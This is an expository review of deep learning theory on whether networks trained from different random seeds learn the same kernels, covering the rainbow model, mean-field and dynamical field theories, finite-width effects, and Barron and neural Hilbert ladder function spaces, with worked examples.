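At the largest width, the new network scored 85% on CIFAR-10, or 89% with a retrained readout, compared with 92% for the original. It kept none of the original's hidden neurons, so the accuracy of these networks does not depend much on particular neurons. Still, the error rate nearly doubled with the original readout, from 8% to 15%, and narrower networks lost more accuracy.

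It is less clear how much the learned covariances contribute. Guth and colleagues note that most fixed convolutional kernels score below 83%, but they also cite the kernel of Shankar and colleagues, which reaches about 90% without learned features. A score of 89% therefore does not show that a network needs learned features.

A better control would be the same scattering network with white random weights at every layer and a trained readout. If it scored 75%, the learned covariances would account for 14 points of the 89%, but if it scored 87%, they would account for only two. Guth and colleagues instead compare their result with published scores for other architectures. Some of the 85% could also come from the last rotation, which fits the new activations to those of the trained network, because the trained network's activations already reflect the labels.

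The resampling experiment shows that Gaussian neurons with the right covariances are nearly sufficient in this setting, but it does not show that the learned covariances are necessary.

When Guth and colleagues applied the same analysis to scattering networks trained on ImageNet, they found the Gaussian approximation inadequate at practical widths. They connect this with reports that some neurons in ImageNet networks specialise in recognisable objects or patterns. A single Gaussian spreads neurons smoothly around zero, so it cannot represent distinct groups of specialised neurons. A mixture of several Gaussians might work better and would still fit the general rainbow model.

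Schröder and colleagues also found some support for the Gaussian model. Their formula for the test error captured the learning curves of some networks trained by gradient descent. But those networks were in the lazy regime, so the result provides little evidence about covariances that training has changed substantially.

### The seed remains in the weights

Guth and colleagues also followed the weights of a seven-layer scattering network during training. They projected each neuron's weights onto the principal directions of its layer's final covariance. For each direction, they compared these projections with those from before training, separating changes in overall size from changes in the neurons' relative positions.

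Most of the change was in size. Training stretched the weights along the leading directions first, then along weaker ones, while the neurons largely kept their relative positions. In the fourth layer, which has 512 neurons, the cosine between the starting and final lists remained of order 1. Two unrelated lists of that length typically have a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04. The weights at time t are therefore approximately

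W(t) ≈ W(0) C(t)^(1/2),

where W(0) is the starting table and C(t) is the covariance learned so far.

For example, suppose a neuron starts with weights (0.5, −1.2) and training triples the spread of the layer's weights along the first axis. The neuron ends near (1.5, −1.2), and dividing its first weight by three approximately recovers the initial weights. If we know the covariance of a layer's trained weights, we can similarly recover most of its random initialisation.

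Networks trained from two different seeds can have almost identical kernels even though each network's weights still show clear traces of its own initialisation. This is because, in a wide layer, any other draw of the weights with the same covariance gives nearly the same kernel.

The stretching might also explain why the Gaussian model works here, since stretching a Gaussian cloud of neurons gives another Gaussian cloud. Guth and colleagues add that a strongly non-Gaussian distribution of starting weights might not keep its form through training, or might lead to poor performance. So the learned distribution could still depend on the distribution used for initialisation, even if it does not depend on the random seed.

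This result may not carry over to other training recipes. Guth and colleagues turned off weight decay for this experiment, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With their usual CIFAR-10 settings, weight decay alone would shrink the contribution of the starting weights by about 20% over all of training. Their ImageNet recipe for ResNet-18 has a learning rate ten times higher and many more steps, so decay alone would shrink that contribution by a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million, in the first 30 epochs.

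The trained weights could still depend partly on the starting weights, because the gradient may keep amplifying patterns that were present at the start. In directions that training does not amplify, essentially nothing of the starting weights would remain. This fits the measured ResNet-18 covariances, which showed almost none of the noise pattern left by initialisation.

### Neurons may not stay independent

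None of these experiments directly tests whether neurons are independent. Guth and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden as evidence against independence. It suggests that after long training, a network with one hidden layer has a smaller error than independent neurons could achieve.

Very weak dependence between neurons would be enough to cancel their errors. Suppose the output is the average of d neurons' random contributions, each with variance v. If the contributions are independent, the output has variance v/d. If every pair has a correlation of −1/(d − 1), the errors cancel exactly and the output has no variance. For 512 neurons, that correlation is about −0.002, far too small to notice when comparing two neurons. The distribution of each neuron on its own does not change, so histograms of projected weights would not show the dependence.

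Resampling would destroy such cancellation, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy from 92% to 85%, and why retraining the readout recovers four of the seven points. The drop could equally come from weights that are not quite Gaussian. Building a layer from real neurons taken from many aligned networks could separate the two explanations. This would keep the true distribution of the weights but remove any coordination between neurons, so a loss of accuracy would suggest that neurons in the same trained network depend on each other.

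This kind of dependence between neurons does not necessarily make kernels differ between seeds, because neurons that cancel one another's errors might approach the shared distribution even faster than independent neurons would.

### Which weights do networks share?

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) tested whether covariances shared across seeds are also shared across networks trained on different images or labels. They used versions of VGG-11, a convolutional network with eight convolutional layers, and first averaged the covariance of the spatial filter weights over all pairs of channels. From the second layer on, the leading eigenvectors formed nearly the same set of patterns at every depth. The set also stayed much the same for filters 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and even for random labels.

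Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial filters to these patterns, so the network learned only how to combine channels. This simplified network kept most of the original accuracy. To compare two such networks, they aligned the activations, rotated the channel weights to match and removed the part of each covariance they would expect from random starting weights.

They scored the similarity of the remaining covariances on a scale where 0 is the similarity between a covariance and a randomly rotated copy of itself, and 1 is the similarity between a covariance and a new estimate of it from neurons drawn with that covariance. A score of 1 does not require a perfect match, because even two samples from the same distribution differ. Removing the random part also prevents agreement that existed before training from raising the score.

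Two networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds had very similar leading eigenvectors. Networks trained on different image collections, including two trained on separate sets of 100 ImageNet classes, also shared many of these eigenvectors. The similarity decreased in deeper layers, where the weights presumably become more specific to the classes.

Labels made a much bigger difference. A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2, although they had the same architecture and were trained on the same images. Two networks trained on random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer, even when their labels differed. The shared covariances therefore cannot come from the architecture and the images alone. They seem to depend on the kind of task, including how the labels relate to the images.

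The figure of 0.2 may exaggerate the effect of the labels. Guth and Ménard trained the random-label networks four times as long, so training time could account for some of the difference. Rotation is also less reliable when two networks have different kernels. If their activations do not match well, their weight covariances will look different even if the neurons do similar things.

This is also in some tension with the earlier finding that principal components of the activations, computed without labels, nearly determine the weight covariances in early layers. One possible explanation is that the activations depend on the labels through the weights below them. The second layer's weight covariance could be nearly determined by its input activations in both networks and still differ between them, because the labels had already changed the first layer.

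Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) present evidence for shared weights in transformers in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They collected more than 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers, 50 LLaMA language models and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that specialises an existing model for a new task. Within each architecture, they subtracted the average weights at each layer and looked for directions that many models share. They found that a few directions accounted for most of the remaining variation, and concluded that networks converge to shared subspaces regardless of initialisation, task or domain.

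We cannot learn much about seeds from the adapters, because they all modify the same pretrained model and therefore start in the same coordinates. Their shared directions could come from that model, from similarities between the tasks or from both. Kaushik and colleagues also bound how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. To apply this bound to weights, they assume that all models are linear approximations around the same pretrained weights. They note that several of their collections do not fit this assumption because the models were trained from scratch, and present the theory as motivation rather than proof.

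Models trained from scratch are the more relevant case because, under the rainbow model, their hidden layers should share directions only after alignment. The procedure of Kaushik and colleagues takes aligned weights as input and does not compute a rotation. If hidden layers from independent seeds shared a subspace even without rotation, that would count against the rainbow model. A stronger test for transformers would be to train several from different seeds, align their activations layer by layer and compare the rotated covariances, as Guth and Ménard did for VGG networks.

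## Can theory predict the learned kernel from training?

Guth and colleagues measure the rainbow model's covariances in trained networks, whereas a theory of training would derive the kernel from the data, the architecture and the learning rule. Such theories exist for very wide networks, where the kernel does not depend on the random seed even when training changes the features a great deal. However, their equations are practical to solve only for small problems.

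### One hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is an average over its d neurons:

f(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩).

Neuron i has input weights wᵢ and readout weight aᵢ. We divide the sum over neurons by d, whereas lazy networks divide it by √d. Dividing by d makes each neuron's contribution smaller, so the weights have to move much further to fit the labels. We multiply the learning rate by d to allow this larger movement.

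Let δⱼ = yⱼ − f(xⱼ) be the error on example j. Gradient descent on half the squared error gives

dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ Σⱼ δⱼ σ′(⟨wᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ and daᵢ/dt = Σⱼ δⱼ σ(⟨wᵢ, xⱼ⟩).

Other neurons enter the equations for neuron i only through the errors, which depend on the average f. In a very wide network, the law of large numbers makes this average the same for every seed at the start of training, so the first errors are the same too. Neurons that start with equal weights then move identically in every network, so the distribution of neurons a moment later is also the same for every seed. The same argument applies at each later moment, so the distribution follows a path that depends on the initialisation law but not on the seed.

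For one layer, this resolves the earlier concern that training on a common error would make neurons depend on one another. The common error is deterministic in the limit, so it cannot correlate them. The random starting function f₀ also disappears, because it is an average of d independent terms with mean zero and its size is therefore about 1/√d. In the lazy limit, by contrast, f₀ stays large.

Simon and colleagues trace this "mean-field" limit to several papers from 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen showed that the distribution of neurons obeys a partial differential equation, and Chizat and Bach gave conditions under which training reaches the lowest possible loss.

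### How long does the limit hold?

With a finite number d of neurons, f differs slightly from its limit, so the errors do too, and these differences can build up during training. If they can grow as fast as eᵗ, a starting difference of 1/√d could reach eᵗ/√d by time t. Keeping this below 0.1 takes about a million neurons up to time 4.6, but more than 10⁸⁸ up to time 100. For inputs with p dimensions, general estimates of this kind cover only times up to about log p, unless the width grows faster than any power of p. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) points out that this is probably too short for many interesting problems, and gives conditions under which a width polynomial in p is enough for a training time polynomial in p.

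*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) removes the time limit for tasks that the infinitely wide network learns quickly. Suppose the infinite network's loss approaches the minimum at least as fast as 1/tᶜ. Under some further conditions, which in effect require c to be above 2, the squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is always at most a polynomial in p divided by d^min(1, c/6). Halving this bound takes four times as many neurons at c = 3, and twice as many when c is 6 or more. One still has to show separately that the infinite network learns the task that fast.

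Adding Gaussian noise to every update makes long training easier to analyse. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) lists several bounds for noisy training that hold at all times, and notes that results under milder assumptions remain largely open.

### Deep networks

In a deeper network, each hidden weight connects two neurons, so a neuron's path depends on more than the output errors. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) tracks kernels instead of weights, using dynamical mean-field theory, which came from the physics of disordered magnets. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes this method as reducing millions of interacting weights to one representative neuron with a random path.

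The replacement works because of the form of a gradient step. Each step adds products to a layer's weight table, and each product multiplies a backward signal at the neuron above by an activation at the neuron below. The backward signal gᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to neuron i's input. When a new input x arrives at time t, the layer multiplies the stored activations by the new ones and adds up the results. That gives an inner product of activations, which is a kernel value. The total input to neuron i is therefore

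uᵢ(x, t) = (part from the starting weights) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ δⱼ(s) Φ(x, t; xⱼ, s) gᵢ(xⱼ, s) ds.

Here Φ is the activation kernel of the layer below, extended to compare activations at two times, t and s. The number γ₀ sets how strongly features change. The network divides its output by γ₀, so training is lazy when γ₀ is close to zero.

Each layer also has a gradient kernel G, the average product of its backward signals on two inputs at two times. The NTK at any moment is the sum over layers of Φ in each layer times G in the next, and it determines how the outputs change. Two further functions describe the correlations that arise because the forward and backward passes use the same starting weights.

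At infinite width, Φ and G are the same for every seed, and the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. We need the kernels to find that distribution, however, and we need the distribution to find the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the two together by repeated guessing:

1. Guess Φ and G for every layer, and compute the NTK and the training errors from them.
2. Draw many sample neurons, using Gaussian random functions with the guessed kernels for the parts that come from the starting weights.
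3. Solve each sample neuron's path through training.
4. Average over the samples to get new kernels, mix these with the old ones, and start again.

For a network with three hidden layers, about 15 rounds were usually enough. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the solution on networks of this depth trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, and the measured kernels matched the predicted ones almost perfectly once the networks were about 500 units wide. They also tested simpler approximations, such as a fixed NTK or small corrections to it, which worked when γ₀ was small but failed when features changed a lot.

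With n examples and T time steps, the theory's computing time grows as (nT)³. For ten images and 100 steps, this is about a billion operations. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the same number of steps, it would be over 10²⁰, and a single kernel would have 25 trillion entries. The theory takes less computation than training an actual network only when the width is far greater than nT. It also assumes that n and T stay fixed as the width grows, and Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the derivation as not entirely rigorous.

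### A kernel we can work out by hand

For a linear network with one hidden layer, we can follow Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculation without any sampling. Suppose the n training inputs have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another, and every starting weight has variance 1. Let h be the list of a neuron's values ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ on the training inputs, and let a be its readout weight. With f, y and δ now standing for lists over the training inputs, gradient descent gives

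dh/dt = γ₀ a δ and da/dt = γ₀ ⟨δ, h⟩.

Let H be the average of hhᵀ over neurons, which is the activation kernel, and let G be the average of a². The outputs are f = (average of ah)/γ₀. Differentiating these averages gives

dH/dt = γ₀²(δfᵀ + fδᵀ), dG/dt = 2γ₀²⟨f, δ⟩ and df/dt = (H + G)δ.

These equations don't refer to individual neurons. In a very wide network, every seed starts with H equal to the identity, G = 1 and f = 0, so training follows the same path for every seed.

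Because δ starts equal to y, all the changes happen along y. Write q for the value of H in that direction, and |f| for the length of f. Then q grows at the rate 2γ₀²|f|(|y| − |f|). G starts at the same value and grows at the same rate, so G = q, and |f| grows at the rate 2q(|y| − |f|). Dividing one rate by the other gives dq/d|f| = γ₀²|f|/q, so q² = 1 + γ₀²|f|². Training stops when f = y, and the learned kernel is

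H = I + (√(1 + γ₀²|y|²) − 1) yyᵀ/|y|².

For eight inputs, four labelled +1 and four labelled −1, |y|² is 8. At γ₀ = 1, q rises from 1 to 3. The kernel value for two different inputs starts at 0 and ends at 0.25 if they have the same label, or −0.25 if they have opposite labels. For each input paired with itself, the value rises from 1 to 1.25. The network has learned to group inputs by label. If γ₀ is close to zero, the network fits the same labels, but the kernel stays at the identity.

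The learned kernel no longer depends on the random seed, but it still depends on the distribution of the initial weights. If every starting weight has variance 2, the same calculation gives q = √(4 + 8), or about 3.46, and the kernel in the other directions is 2 instead of 1. The cosine between two inputs with the same label falls from 0.2 to about 0.08.

The learned kernel also changes which functions are easy to fit later. Producing the labels y takes a squared norm of 8 under the starting kernel and 8/3 under the learned one. A labelling perpendicular to y needs the same squared norm under both. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses a kernel of this form to study a second task. If the features stay frozen after the first task, learning the second is kernel regression with the learned kernel.

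### What finite width changes

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate how far finite-width networks deviate from this limit. Throughout training, the kernels' variance across seeds is of order 1/d, as it is for an untrained layer. Training changes the size of the variance for a given d, because random differences between kernels cause different errors, which push the kernels further apart or closer together.

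In the two-layer examples, stronger feature learning made networks trained from different seeds more alike. The NTK's variance across seeds rose early in training and then fell to a lower level, and predictions on a test point varied less in richer networks than in lazy ones. In deeper networks, the variance of the activation kernels accumulates from layer to layer, which fits the usual finding that later layers agree least across seeds. Strong feature learning can amplify this accumulation, but it also makes the kernels larger, and their variance still fell relative to their squared size.

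More data can have the opposite effect. For a two-layer linear network with perpendicular inputs, the variance of the training errors grows as n/d, so the approximation breaks down once the number of training examples n is comparable to the width d. CIFAR-10 has far more training images than most networks have channels. These images are not perpendicular, so the effective number of examples may be much smaller, but the simple 1/d correction may still be too small for realistic training sets.

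Finite width also shifts the average kernel. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10 and averaged the outputs at each width. Narrow networks still trained more slowly than wide ones, although averaging should have removed most of the difference if narrow networks only varied around the wide one. Such a shift could explain why Kornblith and colleagues found networks more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network.

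### Do real networks agree across widths?

The largest test of the limit is in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023). They scaled their networks so that training changes the features at any width, and mostly trained them on examples the networks had not seen before. Simulating the infinite network would have taken too much computation, so they checked whether networks behaved more like the widest one they had trained as width increased.

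| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (language) | One pass | About 4,000 |

Beyond these widths, the loss curves and the predictions on individual test examples nearly coincided. Vyas and colleagues also report that CKA with the widest network rose with width. The predictions are better evidence, because width alone can inflate CKA but cannot make two networks make the same prediction on a particular image.

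In ResNet-18, the distribution of inputs to neurons in the last block was also nearly the same at every large width after training, although it had changed from Gaussian to clearly non-Gaussian. A Gaussian rainbow layer should give a Gaussian distribution for each input, so this result supports the general rainbow model but counts against the Gaussian version for this network. In a transformer trained on Wikitext-103, the distribution stayed fairly close to Gaussian.

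On the harder tasks, narrow networks eventually fell behind wide ones, so the width needed to stay close to the limit grows with training time. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, which again suggests a shift in the average output. With repeated passes over the same data, performance on the training set no longer converged with width, even for the widest networks, although performance on test data still did.

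Vyas and colleagues found that widening a network did not remove the effect of data order. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, individual batches caused the same small jumps in the loss at different widths. The infinite-width limit is therefore deterministic only for a given sequence of batches, and two infinitely wide networks that see the data in different orders could still learn different kernels.

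### The Bayesian route

Another approach is to study the kernel a network has after very long, noisy training, rather than follow training step by step. If every update includes weight decay and Gaussian noise, the weights eventually follow a fixed distribution. It has the form of a Bayesian posterior, in which the probability of each setting of the weights is proportional to its probability under a Gaussian prior times a factor that shrinks as its loss grows. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's version of this training, the influence of the starting weights decays exponentially, so the final distribution depends on the prior instead of the seed or the initialisation law. The noise still makes each network different, so their kernels agree only if the networks are wide enough to average it out.

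We can redo the worked example in this way. Let every weight have a prior variance of 1, and require the network to fit the labels exactly. In a wide network, the most probable value of q is the one that minimises

q − ln q + γ₀²|y|²/q.

The first two terms measure how unusual the hidden weights are under the prior, and together they are smallest at q = 1. The last term measures how large the readout has to be, and it falls as q grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives q² − q − γ₀²|y|² = 0, so for |y|² = 8 and γ₀ = 1, q is about 3.37, whereas gradient descent gave 3. Both methods strengthen the kernel along the labels, but by different amounts, so a kernel can be independent of the seed and still depend on the learning rule.

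With the lazy scaling, the last term becomes |y|²/(dq). As the width grows with the data fixed, this term vanishes and q returns to 1, so feature learning occurs only at finite width. Simon and colleagues describe a line of work, including a 2023 paper by Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, that starts from this fixed-kernel limit and then accounts for finite width to calculate how the kernel adapts to the data.

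Another approach lets the number of examples grow in proportion to the network's width. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites results for linear and nonlinear networks in this setting, where a few numbers describe how the data changes the kernel. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) concludes that simplified mean-field and Bayesian theories can capture both how kernels change and how finite networks outperform their fixed-kernel limits. Bayesian theories are often easier to solve than dynamical ones, but ordinary training stops long before it would reach the distribution they describe, so their predictions may not match its results.

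### Reading the covariance from the gradients

Another proposal links the first layer's weight covariance directly to the function the network has learned. According to the neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2024, the trained first-layer weights W₁ satisfy

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and the average is over the data. Dividing the left side by the number of neurons gives the weight covariance. If f depends on x only through ⟨v, x⟩, for example, every gradient points along v, so the first layer should amplify v and nothing else.

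If the ansatz were exact, two networks that computed the same function would have the same first-layer covariance up to a constant, whatever their seeds. Comparing them would require no alignment rotation, because the first layer receives the inputs directly. But the ansatz does not predict the kernel from the data alone, since the right side of its equation contains the trained network's gradients.

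Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic, inexact and only partly explained, though often strikingly accurate for the leading directions. The worked example shows one way the rule can fail. The trained linear network has a weight covariance of 3 along the learned direction and 1 in every other direction, but the gradient is zero in those other directions. The rule therefore gets the leading direction right but misses the covariance that remains from the starting weights.

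Starting from very small weights removes this remainder but exposes another failure. Simon and colleagues note that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) leaves the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ unchanged in a linear network. If the weights start near zero, the two terms stay nearly equal. For the trained function M = W₂W₁, the average on the right side of the ansatz is

MᵀM = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

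So the gradients give the square of W₁ᵀW₁, which has the correct directions but the wrong relative strengths. If a network with two outputs has learned one direction with strength 4 and another with strength 1, the ratio between them is 4 to 1 in W₁ᵀW₁, but the ansatz gives 16 to 1.

### Agreement without averaging

The mean-field theories need a wide network to remove the effect of the random seed, but some forms of training can remove it even in a narrow one. Simon and colleagues cite a proof by Ziyin and Chuang (2025) that, in deep linear networks, the implicit regularisation of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes representations converge. Implicit regularisation is a bias towards some solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than the loss.

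The learned kernel can depend on the initialisation even in a network with one linear neuron, f(x) = awx. If the network has learned the slope aw = 2, its weights could be a = 1 and w = 2, or a = 2 and w = 1. Both pairs compute the same function, but the hidden kernel w²xx′ is four times larger for the first. Gradient flow keeps w² − a² constant, so for a given slope, the starting weights determine the kernel.

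An SGD step with learning rate η on an input x with error δ changes the weights to w + ηδxa and a + ηδxw. The cross terms cancel in the difference of their squares, so the step multiplies w² − a² by 1 − (ηδx)². When ηδx is typically around 0.1, this imbalance shrinks by about 1% per step and is below 1% of its starting value after 500 steps. The two weights end up with equal squares, so the kernel is 2xx′ whatever their starting values.

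This mechanism removes the influence of the initialisation distribution as well as the seed. It requires errors that persist, for instance because the labels are noisy. If the network fits every example exactly, δ goes to zero and any imbalance left at that point stays.

SGD cannot be the main reason that trained networks agree if their agreement depends strongly on width, as experiments by Vyas et al. and Kornblith et al. suggest. In nonlinear networks, SGD could still reduce the differences that come from the initialisation law while width averages out the remaining randomness.

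Another possible explanation is that shared representations ultimately come from shared structure in the data, such as correlations that shape the geometry of learned features. Simon and colleagues cite Karkada and colleagues (2026) among the evidence for this. It could explain why networks with different architectures sometimes learn similar representations, which averaging over neurons cannot explain alone. In the worked example, the labels alone determine which direction the kernel strengthens.

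But the data does not determine the kernel completely. The same eight examples gave q = 1 in lazy training, 3 under gradient descent with γ₀ = 1 and 3.37 in the Bayesian calculation. Guth and Ménard's experiments with random labels suggest that the labels are an essential part of the data.

### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Most of these theories assume that an infinitely wide network is a good model of a real one. Simon and colleagues call a broader version of this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. Under it, practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous equations by dividing the atmosphere into cells. The hypothesis covers depth, learning rate and other finite settings as well as width. It implies that finite size usually worsens performance but saves data, time, memory and computing power.

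Simon and colleagues write that refuting the hypothesis would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. Vyas and colleagues' results mostly support the hypothesis, since wider networks did better on fresh data. When networks overfit repeated data, narrower ones sometimes did better, but stopping training earlier or adding regularisation might give the same benefit, so this is not yet a counterexample.

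The hypothesis is also hard to test because a network can have more than one infinite limit. Dynamical mean-field theory keeps the dataset fixed while the width grows. Developers of large language models tend to increase the data along with the number of parameters, and the resulting limit can depend on the ratio between them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise. If it holds for width, the differences between kernels learned from different seeds are a form of approximation error, and they should shrink as networks get wider, provided the networks see the data in the same order.

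## What class of functions do trained deep networks belong to?

Guth and colleagues answer their first question by placing the functions of trained networks in the RKHS of the learned kernel, which depends on the data but not on the seed. How informative this is depends on whether we want to know which functions a network can represent with any weights and any width, which it can approximate to a given error with few neurons, or which it learns through training. Asking only what a network can represent excludes almost nothing, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs.

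### Every function lies in some RKHS

If we may choose the kernel after seeing the function, membership in an RKHS doesn't rule out any function, because every function f lies in the RKHS of the kernel k(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). This kernel has a single feature, f(x), and a readout weight of 1 on that feature gives f, so f has norm at most 1. The same is true of a function that assigns a random label to every possible photograph, which no network could learn from examples.

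The kernels inside a network have the same problem. Chen (2023), in *Neural Hilbert Ladders*, proves that every finite network lies in the RKHS of its own last activation kernel. The result holds because the output is a readout of the last activations, and it applies to badly trained and well-trained networks alike.

The claim becomes informative once we can describe the kernel without referring to f. The neural tangent kernel meets this condition because it is fixed before training, and the mean-field kernels meet it because the data and the learning rule determine them. A third approach lets the kernel vary with f but restricts how we can build it, and assigns a penalty to each construction. The function spaces below all take this third approach.

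### One hidden layer: Barron space

If we allow any distribution of neurons in the mean-field network with one hidden layer, including distributions over infinitely many neurons, we get functions of the form f(x) = E[aσ(⟨w, x⟩)], where w and a are again a neuron's input and readout weights. The Barron norm of f is the smallest value (strictly, the greatest lower bound) of E[|a| ‖w‖] over all distributions that produce f. Barron space is the set of functions with finite Barron norm.

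*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares this kind of space with the RKHS we get by fixing the neurons in advance. Suppose we spread the neurons evenly over all weight vectors v of length 1, and write f(x) as the average of p(v)σ(⟨v, x⟩) over v. The Barron norm is the smallest average of |p| over all p that give f, and the RKHS norm is the smallest root-mean-square of p. The root-mean-square of p is never smaller than the average of |p|, so the RKHS lies inside Barron space.

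A single ReLU neuron shows how much bigger Barron space is. We can produce the neuron with weights v₀ by concentrating p on a small patch of directions around v₀. If the patch contains a fraction ε of all directions, p must be about 1/ε there. The average of |p| is then 1 for any ε, but the root-mean-square is 1/√ε, which grows without bound as the patch shrinks. When ε is 1/10,000, for example, the root-mean-square is 100.

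For inputs on a circle, no choice of p gives a ReLU neuron a finite RKHS norm. We can write the neuron's response as a sum of waves, where the wave of frequency k has amplitude cₖ. The kernel averages over neurons in every direction, so its eigenvalue at frequency k is cₖ². A function's squared RKHS norm is the sum of its squared amplitudes, each divided by the matching eigenvalue, so for the neuron, every frequency with nonzero cₖ adds exactly 1. There are infinitely many such frequencies, so the neuron is outside the RKHS, although its Barron norm is at most 1.

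Chen describes Barron space as a union of RKHSs, one for each distribution of weights. For ReLU networks, the Barron norm is the smallest RKHS norm over all distributions of unit-length weights. For a single neuron with weights v₀, the distribution that gives the smallest norm puts all its mass on v₀. The kernel is then σ(⟨v₀, x⟩)σ(⟨v₀, x′⟩), which has the same form as the kernel in the objection. But only neurons are available as features with norm 1. Any other function must be built from neurons, and its norm may be very large or infinite.

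The norm also bounds how many neurons we need to approximate a function. If inputs have length at most 1, averaging m randomly drawn neurons gives a network whose squared error is at most the squared norm divided by m. A function with norm 10 therefore needs at most 10,000 neurons for a squared error of 0.01, whatever the input dimension.

However, Barron space leaves out some simple functions that deeper networks compute easily. One is the pyramid max(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, 0). A network with two hidden layers can compute |x₁| and |x₂| with four neurons and the maximum with one more. A finite network with one hidden layer cannot compute the pyramid exactly, because every crease in its output runs along an entire straight line, while the pyramid's creases stop at its edges. Chen cites a proof by Ongie and colleagues that even infinitely many neurons in one hidden layer cannot produce the pyramid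 with a finite norm. Another example is a function that falls steadily with distance from the origin until it reaches zero. Its Barron norm grows exponentially with the input dimension, while the corresponding measure for networks with two hidden layers grows more slowly than the dimension.

### Deep networks as trees

*On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) extends Barron space to deeper networks by repeating its construction, which gives a sequence of "neural tree spaces". The first space contains linear functions plus a constant. A function in each later space is a weighted sum, or integral, of terms σ(g(x)), where every g has norm at most 1 in the previous space. The function's norm is the smallest total of the absolute weights over all such representations.

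For a finite network, this norm is at most the path sum, which adds up the absolute product of the weights along every path from an input to the output. A path with weights 2, 0.5 and 3 contributes 3. E and Wojtowytsch prove that neural tree spaces contain every finite ReLU network and every limit of networks whose path sums stay bounded. Conversely, finite networks can approximate every function f in these spaces. For inputs of length at most R, some network with H hidden layers and m neurons in the last one has a root-mean-square error of at most H(2 + R)‖f‖/√m.

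However, the layer below needs m² neurons, the one below that m³, and so on. The proof gives every neuron its own set of neurons in the layer below, forming a tree, so the number of parameters grows as m^(2H−1). E and Wojtowytsch call this a curse of depth, in contrast to the usual curse of dimensionality. Most of these parameters are zeros between unconnected branches, so a network stored as a tree needs only about m^H.

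### Ladders of kernels

Chen avoids the branching by letting all neurons in a layer share the neurons below. The construction alternates between distributions and kernels:

1. Start with linear functions of the input, which form an RKHS.
2. Choose a distribution μ over functions h in the current RKHS. Each h is the input to one neuron, before the nonlinearity.
3. Compute the kernel k(x, x′) = E[σ(h(x))σ(h(x′))], averaging over μ. Its RKHS is the next level.
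4. Repeat for each hidden layer. The network's output f belongs to the last RKHS.

Chen calls this sequence a neural Hilbert ladder. For a given ladder, the norm of f in the last RKHS is multiplied by one factor per hidden layer, the root-mean-square norm of the functions h in that layer. For ReLU networks, the complexity of f is the smallest such product over all ladders. This again defines a union of RKHSs, which reduces to Barron space when there is one hidden layer.

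By Chen's approximation theorem, if every hidden layer has width m, some network has squared error at most H²C²/m, where C is the complexity of f and inputs have length at most 1. To halve the root-mean-square error, we have to quadruple m. The bounds then imply these increases in the number of parameters:

| Hidden layers | Neural tree, stored as a network | Neural tree, stored as a tree | Neural Hilbert ladder |
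|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 16 |

These are upper bounds, and the two theories measure the size of a function differently, so a particular function might still be smaller when measured as a tree. The same contrast appears in the bound on the gap between error on training data and error on new data, which grows as 2^H for trees but only as the square root of the depth for ladders.

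Depth can add functions to the space that ladders define, which it does not do for the fixed kernels of fully connected ReLU networks. For example, the pyramid belongs to the ladder space for two hidden layers but not to the one for a single hidden layer.

Chen shows that in the mean-field limit, gradient descent moves a network continuously from one ladder to another. In one experiment, Chen trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on 20 points from the curve sin(2x). The second hidden layer's kernel acquired the curve's period and became more aligned with the target than the first layer's kernel did. Chen notes that theory does not yet explain this alignment.

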